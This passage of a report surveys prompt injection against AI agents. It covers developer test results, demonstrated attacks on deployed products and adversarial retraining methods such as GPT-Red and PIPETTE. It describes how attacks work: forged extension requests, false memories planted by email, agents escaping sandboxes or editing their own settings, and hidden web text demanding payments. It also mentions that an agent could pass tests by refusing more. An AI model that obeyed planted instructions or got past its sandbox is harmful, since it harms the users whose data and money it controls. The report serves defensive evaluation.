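Anyone who builds a browser agent on Opus 5 without Anthropic's safeguards can't count on the zero result, and neither can some users of Anthropic's own products. Claude Cowork, the product in the browser test, always runs the probes, but auto mode is optional. Anthropic didn't include Opus 5 with only the probes in the test, so the card has no browser result for people who use Cowork without auto mode.

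The scenarios were also fixed. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had already used 129 browser environments for Opus 4.8. Keeping them out of training stops the model from memorising them, but a developer can still learn from repeated results which safeguards do well on them. Anthropic doesn't report whether the red-teamers could study auto mode and write new attacks for it. If they couldn't, the zero resembles the near-zero rates that many defences had before Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a live bug bounty, but the bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready when its card came out.

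Anthropic describes its tests as generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the exact scenario and risk detection if they keep trying. That is fair for the coding and computer use tests, where the attacker got 200 attempts. But in the browser test the attacker got only 10 attempts per scenario, compared with 100 in late 2025.

Anthropic also argues that the two parts of auto mode fail independently, since the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. But checking at different points doesn't make their mistakes independent. For example, both could miss a fake bill that the user has asked the agent to pay. The injection results don't include the share of ordinary tasks that auto mode blocks by mistake.

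The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, holds that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible but that defences against particular cases are improving. The browser test fits this view well, because it is strong evidence that auto mode stops the attacks Anthropic had collected but weak evidence about attacks not yet written.

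### Which results developers publish

Anthropic publishes more detail than its main competitors, which partly explains why so much of the argument is about Claude. VentureBeat notes that the Opus 4.8 card separates results by surface, while other developers' cards don't. Anthropic also reports results with and without safeguards, the number of scenarios hijacked, and some embarrassing figures, such as 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser.

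OpenAI's card for Astra gives only one average for OpenAI's own indirect attacks and one combined rate for Gray Swan's coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios. It does not compare Astra with and without safeguards. In an appendix dated 22 September, OpenAI reports substantial improvements for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on its internal test, but gives no results on Gray Swan's attacks.

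The Gray Swan results for Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Opus 5 card come from a competitor, Anthropic, which says that Gemini's isn't comparable. A single rate from a competitor is of limited use to someone choosing a browser agent. Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of only 5.5% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the red-teamers hijacked it in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios when it had no safeguards.

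## Attacks on deployed agents

Developers test the attack routes they have thought of, but a real product may have others because it runs alongside other software, keeps files between tasks and accepts add-ons from strangers. Evidence of attacks on real products comes in three grades. In a demonstration, researchers attack a product, usually through their own accounts. An injection found in the wild shows that somebody has planted instructions for other people's agents to read. Confirmed harm means that a victim lost something because an agent followed planted instructions.

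### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, was an early demonstration of an attack on a deployed agent. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) reports that a single email could make Copilot leak sensitive data even if the user never opened the email or clicked on anything. Teaching staff not to follow suspicious links, as companies do, didn't help because Copilot read the email itself. Copilot had all three properties listed in Meta's Rule of Two: it processed a stranger's text, had access to private data and could send data out. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

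### Forged requests

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts four attack demonstrations within about ten days in July 2026, including one against Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act through accounts the user is already signed in to.

In April, the security company LayerX showed that any other extension could give instructions to Claude for Chrome, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. In May, Anthropic limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks, so other extensions could no longer write their own instructions. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start any of the nine with a forged click, because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had clicked.

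By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in this mode, and at 9.6 for users who had switched on "Act without asking". Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the 7 July version and found the flaw still there. By 14 July, Anthropic had released neither a fix nor an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier used in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

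The task reaches Claude as the user's own request. The attacker doesn't put instructions in any data, although Manifold classes this as indirect prompt injection. A model that ignored every injection would still carry out the task, so the attack worked with all three Claude models the user could choose.

ChatGPT's agent builder had a similar weakness, which the security company Zenity named AgentForger. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes how one phishing link could create a new agent with access to the victim's connected services. The agent then checked the attacker's inbox every five minutes. The builder acted on the prompt that arrived with the link when it should have asked the user to confirm it first. Limits on an agent give little protection if the attacker's text can change them. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue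 AI agent*, the same prompt could also switch off human approval for sensitive actions.

According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, the company reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June. OpenAI fixed it within four days by removing the part of the link that carried the prompt. This was an ordinary software repair that didn't require the model to get better at recognising injections.

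### Memory

Many assistants now keep notes about their users and read them at the start of each session. An injection that gets into these notes can affect the agent long after the email that carried it has gone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, built an attack of this kind called MemGhost. It sends one email and gets no feedback from the victim's agent. To succeed, it has to do three things:

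- make the agent save a false memory
- keep any sign of this out of the agent's reply
- change what the agent does in a later session

In one test case, the false memory was that the user's daily limit for payments through Zelle, a US money transfer service, had risen to $10,000.

An AgentDojo run ends with the user's task, so it wouldn't record harm a week later. Zhang and colleagues point out that other tests start with an already corrupted memory, so they don't test how an attacker could corrupt it. Their benchmark uses a working email server and covers all three steps. MemGhost completed them in 87.5% of 56 test cases on the assistant OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and several kinds of defence didn't stop it.

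That figure is for agents working in the background, where the user may see no reply. The attack generally succeeded less often when the user was present. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) adds that the tests began with the email already in an inbox that the agent reads, so they don't show whether a spam filter would have stopped it. The tests used real software but simulated inboxes and users.

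Memory also gives an attacker more to steal. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, July 2026) shows Claude sending Paul's name, employer and answers to security questions to a server he controlled, while the conversation looked normal. Claude's memory consists of a daily summary of the user's conversations and a tool that searches old ones. Paul considers the memory system secure. The leak came from combining it with a web browsing tool that is meant only to read pages. According to Adversa AI, Claude spelled out the stored details through the links it chose to follow. Testing the memory and the browser separately would probably have missed the leak.

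In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco describes MemoryTrap, a demonstrated attack on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. A single poisoned memory could spread to other sessions, other users and the subagents to which Claude Code delegates work. The flaw it exploited has since been fixed.

### Sandboxes and approval boxes

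Several other attacks demonstrated in July got past a system-level defence. Adversa AI's digest covers the first three in the table, and the company discovered the third. Tego AI (2026) announced the fourth in a press release.

| Product | Entry point | What failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, Amazon's programming tool | Hidden text on a web page | Kiro could edit its own settings, which made it start the attacker's tool server | CVE-2026-10591; fixed in version 0.11.130 |
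| Cursor, a programming tool | Tool output or search results | The agent could overwrite the program that enforced its sandbox | CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549, both with a severity of 9.8 |
| Cursor | A link | The confirmation box showed the harmful part of a command off-screen | Still worked in version 3.9.8 |
| Claude Code | An instruction file in a downloaded project | A check on reading files outside the project looked at a shortcut's name, not at the file it led to | Anthropic closed the report |

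Adversa AI also lists a study of seven sandbox escapes in four programming agents. The agents usually escaped by writing files inside the sandbox that trusted programs outside later ran, rather than by breaking out directly. A sandbox therefore has to control what other software does with an agent's files, as well as what the agent does.

Anthropic and Tego AI disagree about what counts as a flaw. When a user opens a project, Claude Code displays a prompt asking whether to trust the folder. Anthropic argues that a user who says yes has already given the project broad access. Tego AI replies that the prompt appears before the user has seen what the project does. Anthropic had fixed the same mistake twice elsewhere in Claude Code, under CVE-2025-59829 and CVE-2026-25724. The consequences are more limited than the press release's headline suggests. The file goes to Anthropic's model by default,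 and reaches the attacker only if the project also redirects Claude Code to another server.

Developers can respond differently to the same attack. LayerX's BioShocking, also from July, used a web page to trick six AI browsers into acting as if they were playing a game and handing over the user's passwords. According to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*, OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act and three smaller companies didn't reply. In August, Zenity took over five AI browsers at the Black Hat security conference. Notebookcheck reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough. Zenity had first shown this type of attack in March on Perplexity's Comet, one of the five browsers.

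### Instructions planted on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang studied how common planted instructions are on the public web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

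The websites' own operators had planted 81% of these, and most weren't attempts to hijack somebody's agent for gain. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to about 15,400. The largest group was meant to make AI systems produce rubbish, while thousands of others told them not to reuse the site's content or were meant to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person, and 13 were meant to steal data.

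The method misses any injection that avoids the usual phrases, such as a fake notice about new payment details. The count is therefore a lower bound, and it probably leaves out the most skilful attacks. Only 54 templates covered 95% of the injections it found. Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections on 13 models summarising pages. The models followed the injections at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the text kept the page's structure. An agent that read a million random pages would encounter about eight with a planted instruction, and would probably follow none of those instructions.

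But attackers can make agents more likely to visit a malicious page by pushing it up the search rankings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that did this, both found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a page posed as the documentation for a programming library. Hidden text told agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the money went to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Reminding agents of the user's task doesn't prevent this kind of injection, because the payment looks like a necessary step in the task. In the other campaign, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to rank the fake site above the real one.

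Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent with 26 models. Four models made the payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank site to be genuine, but not when they could compare it with the real one. This supports the view that access to an independent source helps more than closer reading of a suspicious text. The report describes no payments outside Zscaler's own tests and names no victims.

People have also planted instructions in court documents. Smith describes a petition in Brazil that contained a hidden instruction for the court's AI system to treat it leniently. The system detected and blocked the instruction. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid text in his filings telling any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, but it took away his right to file electronically. These cases are unusual because it is clear who planted the text and what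 happened next.

### Instruction files, tools and skills

Programming agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, which tells them how to work in a particular folder. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding a malicious one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but told the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which can let a thief use accounts without a password. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It doesn't know how the file arrived but suspects a compromised website made the browser download it.

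The researchers reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. They argue there is nothing for either developer to patch, since the agents are supposed to obey AGENTS.md. A website can put a file in the Downloads folder without asking, which was a tolerable risk while only people read such files. Training a model to ignore instructions in data wouldn't help if the software presents AGENTS.md as trusted instructions. Forever Security advises never starting an agent in that folder and keeping sandboxes and approval steps switched on.

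Tools and skills pose a similar problem because users install them for their agents to rely on. In a report that Infosecurity Magazine covered in November, the company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components published for programmers and agents. These included skills and MCP servers, which supply tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Of the skills flagged as suspicious, 26% contained injections or poisoned tool descriptions, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out. None of these skills ran malicious code on installation, so a conventional malware scan might have missed them. Of the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained injections or poisoned descriptions.

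These are percentages of flagged components, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills are malicious. According to the report, the usual software checks work badly here. Many MCP servers run on the publisher's own computers, where customers can't inspect the code. Comparing a new version with an old one often doesn't help, because 82% were malicious from the first version that Ox Security saw. AgentDojo supplies its own benign tools, so a good score on it isn't evidence about this risk. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover this risk either, because it assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

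### Confirmed harm

The Downloads case comes closest to confirmed harm, because the file was on a real customer's computer, but none of these reports identifies a victim who lost money or data to a hijacked agent. Adversa AI's digest lists two entries under incidents for July, the Kiro demonstration and an OpenAI agent's breach of the AI company Hugging Face. The breach did real damage but wasn't a hijacking, because no outsider had planted instructions for the agent.

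A lack of public reports is weak evidence that victims of agent hijacking are rare. Hijacked agents often hide what they have done, and a company that discovers a theft may not announce it or know that an agent was responsible. If, for illustration, each successful hijacking had an independent 1% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that none of fifty hijackings became public.

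Security companies made most of these discoveries, and they gain customers when agents look unsafe, so they have a reason to publish the most alarming cases and describe them in the most alarming way. This incentive is less of a concern when judging whether a particular flaw exists, because a CVE entry or a developer's fix can confirm that. Neither proves that a criminal ever used the flaw. Severity scores don't prove it either, since they measure how much damage an attack could do, not how often anyone tries it.

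Nobody can calculate an attack success rate from these reports, because they leave out failed attempts. Forever Security found one malicious file, but the number of computers it had checked isn't public, and neither is the number of agents that read such a file and ignored it. A developer whose probes scan tool results could count the injections its agents encounter and check a sample of those runs to see how many succeeded. This count would still leave out any injections the probes didn't recognise.

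## Retraining agents on newly found attacks

StruQ and SecAlign trained models on injections built from fixed templates. Several developers now search for attacks that beat their current model and train the next version on those. The cycle has three steps:

1. An attacker, usually a program, searches for injections that hijack the agent.
2. The developer trains the agent to ignore those injections and finish the user's task.
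3. The developer attacks the retrained agent, and any injection that works goes into the next round.

The third step can be misleading if the developer only repeats the old attacks, because the agent may have learned to recognise those and little else. Running the same attack program again produces new injections, but probably in a style the agent saw in training. To find out whether the agent resists unfamiliar attacks, the developer needs an attacker that played no part in the training.

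### Gemini 2.5

Google's experience with Gemini shows how much the choice of retest matters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google used automated attacks to generate many thousands of successful injections. It then reran the model on them with an added warning not to reveal private information, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

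Google first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections it had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Google then ran three attack programs afresh against Gemini 2.5 to try to steal a user's passport number through an email or calendar tool. The table shows their success rates on Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5.

| Attack program | Email | Calendar |
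|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Retraining nearly stopped Beam Search, which uses strings of random tokens, but was less effective against the other two programs, which write ordinary sentences. Google reports an average reduction of about 47%, which is the mean fall in percentage points across the table. But an attacker would choose TAP, whose success rate in the calendar test hardly changed. TAP also needed only half as many queries as against Gemini 2.0.

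Google concedes that without the fresh attacks it would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show that some protection carries over to a new tool. But Google used the same three programs in training and testing, and it calls any protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable".

Retraining was more useful when combined with another defence. Adding the warning about private information cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. Most of the reduction came from the warning, but it could stop an agent from sharing information that its user wants to share.

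### OpenAI's browser agent

In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. OpenAI had trained this attacker with reinforcement learning, which suits attacks that take many steps to succeed or fail. The company says the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that some of its strategies had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports.

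OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacker, focusing on the attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model, since a record of a successful attack can reveal weaknesses in monitoring or in the agent's standing instructions. OpenAI says it can use the same process for attacks by real criminals.

The published evidence is one example. The attacker sent the user an email containing an instruction to resign. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. According to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*, OpenAI said the updated safeguards detected and blocked this attack.

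OpenAI did not define the new class of attack, say how many attacks it had found or publish success rates before and after the update. A spokesperson declined to tell reporters whether the changes had measurably reduced successful injections. OpenAI had good reason to withhold the injections themselves, but publishing success rates would have helped attackers little. Blocking one example that OpenAI had already used to improve its defences is very weak evidence of how well those defences block other attacks.

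### GPT-Red

OpenAI published much more about its next attacker in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on a limited collection of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in it. They use self-play instead, training the attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it hijacks a defender, and the defender earns one when it resists and completes its task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

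The attacks must be ones an outsider could carry out. GPT-Red can usually change only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, and automatic checks reject anything else. It can also attack systems it did not train on. After practising on a simulation, it hijacked the agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

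OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that direct attacks through the chat that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. For indirect attacks, OpenAI says only that Sol resists more than 97% on several tests involving developer tools and browsing. It also reports no loss of ordinary abilities.

Many of OpenAI's figures come from tests that used new scenarios but the same attacker, GPT-Red, that had generated attacks for GPT-5.6's training. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited with injections in images, so GPT-5.6 probably got less training against these attacks.

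An outside test in September 2026 suggests that other gaps remain. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes new attacker models, each trained against one of the smaller versions of GPT-5.6 on programming tasks from AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, which the attackers had not trained on, they succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna 41.7% of the time on one attempt and 72.5% within ten. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 10.4% and 29.9%. TechRepublic reported that in OpenAI's internal results for Luna and Terra, the company's own indirect attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time. The tasks were different, so comparing these rates doesn't measure overfitting exactly, but a newly trained attacker could clearly find much that OpenAI's training had missed. Wallace and colleagues themselves write that robustness "remains far from solved".

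### When a better attacker produces a weaker defence

The PIPETTE study tested whether an attacker with more successes provides better training material. It used two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user and injection tasks from AgentDyn. PISmith hijacked the model at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer did so on 33.39% of the pairs and collected 4,282.

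The researchers then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo pairs, using three attacks that were new to the models. One was a static attack that imitates chat markup, and the other two were searches that revise their injections up to about 250 times per pair. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and with supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column gives results for PIPETTE-Red, the researchers' own attack program.

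| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |

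PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but in two of those the difference was only one or two pairs. Even the gap between 19 and 11 would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results were independent samples. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

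The June 2026 paper on RETA, by He and colleagues, had reported a similar result. Adding RL-Hammer's attacks to Qwen3-4B's training made the model better at resisting attacks like those, but the success rate of a family of attacks it hadn't been trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Rewordings of the same trick

He and colleagues propose that this happens because the attack programs get stuck on one strategy. Once a program finds a strategy that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can keep earning rewards without looking for another. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent retrained on thousands of such rewordings may learn to resist one trick but still fall for others.

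To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection in a program's collection worked, without details such as account numbers. They condensed the descriptions into a list of up to 32 recurring strategies. A second language model graded, from 0 to 1, how completely the list explained attacks from outside the collection. If a program kept finding relevant new strategies, this grade should have risen as its collection grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after an early stage.

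PIPETTE-Red uses the same grade to reward new strategies. In addition to the usual reward for success, each injection earns

novelty reward = S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the injection hijacks the agent and 0 if it fails, and E is how completely the strategies found so far explain it. A successful rewording with an E of 0.9 earns 0.1, while a successful injection with an E of 0.2 earns 0.8. Failed injections earn nothing, so the program can't profit from writing strange text that doesn't work. It rebuilds the list every 25 training steps, after which a strategy that was new no longer earns much. Its final grades on the outside attacks were about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

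Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the best result in all four settings, but variety may not be the only reason. PIPETTE-Red also hijacked the most training pairs and collected the most injections, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B. It trained on 12 pairs at each step, compared with four for its rivals. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the result, because it didn't help PISmith. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause. They also haven't checked the grading model against human judgement.

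If they are right, the number of successful attacks in a developer's training set is a poor measure of the set's value. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques the testing covered.

### Training the agent to carry on

The other half of PIPETTE is designed to keep the agent from learning to abort whenever its data looks odd. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that aborts gets the same zero reward as one that obeys the injection, even though the two failures need different corrections.

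PIPETTE trains the agent to make two checks before it acts: whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also scores individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is, so the software can calculate how likely the model would be to write a token if told to ignore the injection (p⁺) or to follow it (p⁻). Before some scaling, the score is

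token score = log(p⁺ / p⁻)

A token scores about 1.4 if it is four times as likely when the model ignores the injection as when the model follows it, and about −1.4 if the reverse is true. Because each token gets its own score, the model can learn which part of a response went wrong without abandoning the whole task.

After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of AgentDojo's user tasks with no attack present, up from 62%, and Llama completed 41%, up from 40%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same injections lowered Qwen's figure to 60%. Because AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks, the two gains are best read as no loss of performance rather than an improvement.

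### PIPETTE's results and their limits

After the full PIPETTE training, static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against both small models. The researchers tested the full method against adaptive attacks on three models, but not on Qwen3-4B. They searched for attacks with TAP, which Google had also used, and with the genetic search that Nasr and colleagues had used against published defences.

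| Model | TAP, before and after PIPETTE | Genetic search, before and after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% → 0% | 17.5% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40% → 2.5% | 70% → 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50% → 5% | 92.5% → 10% |

These are large improvements, but each percentage comes from the same 40 pairs. The researchers chose pairs on which static attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across AgentDojo. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on the much larger models in commercial agents.

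The attackers were also fairly weak. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the injections and was not told how PIPETTE works, so the attacks were iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive. The same genetic search succeeded 12.5% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, whereas Nasr and colleagues' version succeeded 96% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter one. The models and tasks differed, but a stronger attacker might well raise the attack success rates against PIPETTE too.

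PIPETTE also goes through the cycle only once. The researchers attacked the original model, retrained it and stopped, so the training could not correct any weakness it introduced. No independent replication has appeared, and He and colleagues plan to release their code only on publication.

### Evidence that training carries over

Two other studies are more encouraging about unfamiliar attacks. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on three predefined attack strategies reduced the success rate of three unseen strategies from 37.19% to 26.92%. Training on all six reduced it only slightly further, to 25.45%, so most of the benefit did not depend on training with the tested strategies. But more than a quarter of attacks succeeded either way, which suggests that limited coverage of strategies was not the only weakness of this training.

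*CoDeL* (2026) trains the attacker and defender together, as GPT-Red does. Attacks from *AutoDojo* succeeded against the resulting agent 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign. On ASPI, another set of adaptive attacks, the rates were 12.4% and 17.5%. CoDeL's defender had not trained on either set of attacks, but it had trained on AgentDojo, which both sets use. PIPETTE's test was harder in this respect, because its agents trained on AgentDyn and had not seen any of AgentDojo's user tasks or injection tasks.

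## How to test a defence again as attacks and agents change

A test can usually confirm that a fault in ordinary software has been fixed. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) argue in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* that it is hard to confirm, even after retraining, that a weakness in an agent has gone or that the fix works in other contexts. The paper is the response of a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, to CAISI's request for information. If they are right, developers need to test a defence at release and then re-validate it, which means testing it again with new attacks after the attacks, the model, the tools or the use have changed.

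### The procedure

Most of these steps guard against a mistake that has made earlier tests misleading.

1. Write down what the attacker controls and knows, such as which texts the attacker can change and whether a filter's scores are visible. Attack success rates are comparable only if the attackers had similar powers.
2. Rerun the attacks from earlier tests. Programmers call this a regression test, and it shows whether a change has reopened an old weakness. Testers should run the old version of the agent again too, because a correction to the test itself can change the score. CAISI had to fix various bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios, for instance.
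3. Write new attacks for the current defence. Old attacks can badly understate what an adaptive attacker would achieve, as when CAISI's new ones raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Testers should also try each new attack with the defence off, since an attack that fails there provides no evidence about the defence.
4. Hold back some user tasks and some attack strategies. The tasks show whether an attack works beyond the requests it was written for, and the strategies show whether the agent resists more than the tricks in its training. Once the developer has fixed a failure on a held-back scenario, that scenario belongs in the regression test, and the testers need a new one.
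5. Allow repeated attempts, and base the number on the product. If an email service blocks a sender after five suspicious messages, and an attacker could easily open 20 accounts, the test should allow 100 attempts.
6. Report each injection task separately, with its severity. This should reflect whether the user can undo the harm. Hayum and colleagues consider draft emails and pending code changes less risky than money transfers and deleted data.
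7. Measure benign utility and utility under attack. Otherwise a developer could pass the test by making the agent refuse more requests.
8. Test the whole product, first with its safeguards on and then with them off. The first result is closer to what users will experience, and the second shows how much they would lose if the safeguards failed. If customers can switch off a safeguard, the product needs a separate test without it.

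The last step makes results harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford University says that each move, from a model to a whole system and then to several agents, adds sources of variation. Testing both with and without safeguards makes it easier to find out why a score has changed.

### How many attempts a claim needs

Suppose that n independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

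(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 129 attempts, the bound is about 2.3%. At any higher success rate, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A lower rate can easily go unnoticed, since even if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 129 would fail 27% of the time.

| Upper bound on the success rate | Attempts needed if none succeeds | Attempts needed if one succeeds |
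|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 129 | About 205 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Repeating attempts on the same scenarios adds less evidence than these figures imply. Anthropic's browser test had 129 scenarios with 10 attempts at each. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would give an upper bound of 0.23%. But when one attempt fails in a scenario, the next is more likely to fail too, so it is safer to count each scenario as a single trial. This raises the bound to 2.3%, which applies to the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of 10 attempts would succeed.

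Comparing two versions of an agent also takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual significance level, testers need about 2,300 independent attempts on each version. A regression test with only 129 attempts would usually miss that rise.

These bounds apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. CAISI could have repeated its strongest existing attack a million times without learning how well its new one would work. To put a bound on future attacks, testers would need a random sample of the attacks people will write, which nobody has. So when new attacks fail, it is more useful to report how many testers tried, how skilled they were, how long they spent and what they knew about the defence.

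### When to test again

Two agents built on the same model can present very different risks, according to Hayum and colleagues. They list ten aspects of a deployment that affect its security, including the agent's inputs, memory and permissions, its isolation from other systems, and human checkpoints. A change in any of these is a reason to test again, even if the model is the same.

| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer apply | Minimum new test |
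|---|---|---|
| New model | It may have lost old strengths or gained new weaknesses | The whole procedure |
| Changed prompt or safeguard | The agent may interpret the same data differently | Regression test, utility and new attacks on the change |
| New tool or permission | A hijacked agent can do more harm | Regression test and new injection tasks |
| New data source, including memory | More people may be able to reach the agent | Every serious injection task through the new source |
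| Newly published class of attack | Earlier tests may not have covered it | Several versions of the attack on every serious injection task |
| Incident or near miss | Somebody has found a route that the tests missed | The same attack, variations on it and any similar routes |
| Time limit | Attackers have better tools, and outside services may have changed | New attacks on the current product |

Testers can add a published attack without rebuilding the test. *AutoDojo* can use the attack either as a text to improve or as a description of a strategy for its attacker to try.

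A company that rents a model may not know when the developer has updated it, so the company should use a fixed version or require notice of changes. It can learn from incidents only if it keeps enough records to investigate them. Hayum and colleagues suggest keeping data about agents' behaviour for a minimum period, such as 30 days, but an injection in an agent's memory could remain inactive for longer than that.

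Setting a maximum time between tests covers changes that nobody has noticed. If new kinds of attack appear at random times, an unnoticed one will circulate for about six and a half weeks on average before the next quarterly test, or about two weeks before the next monthly one. The right interval depends on how much harm the agent could do between tests.

### An email agent that gains a payment tool

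A hypothetical agent reads a small company's email, writes replies and keeps the company's address book up to date. It has passed its hijacking tests, and its developer now wants it to pay bills. Ordinary software will let the agent pay up to £500 to any account in the address book and ask the user about every other payment.

The testers first rerun the old attacks and the ordinary email tasks. The new tool's description is now in every prompt, so the model may behave differently even when nobody mentions money. They then add four things:

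- a stronger attacker, who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox
- new injection tasks, such as paying a stranger, increasing a genuine bill, paying it twice and hiding a warning from the bank
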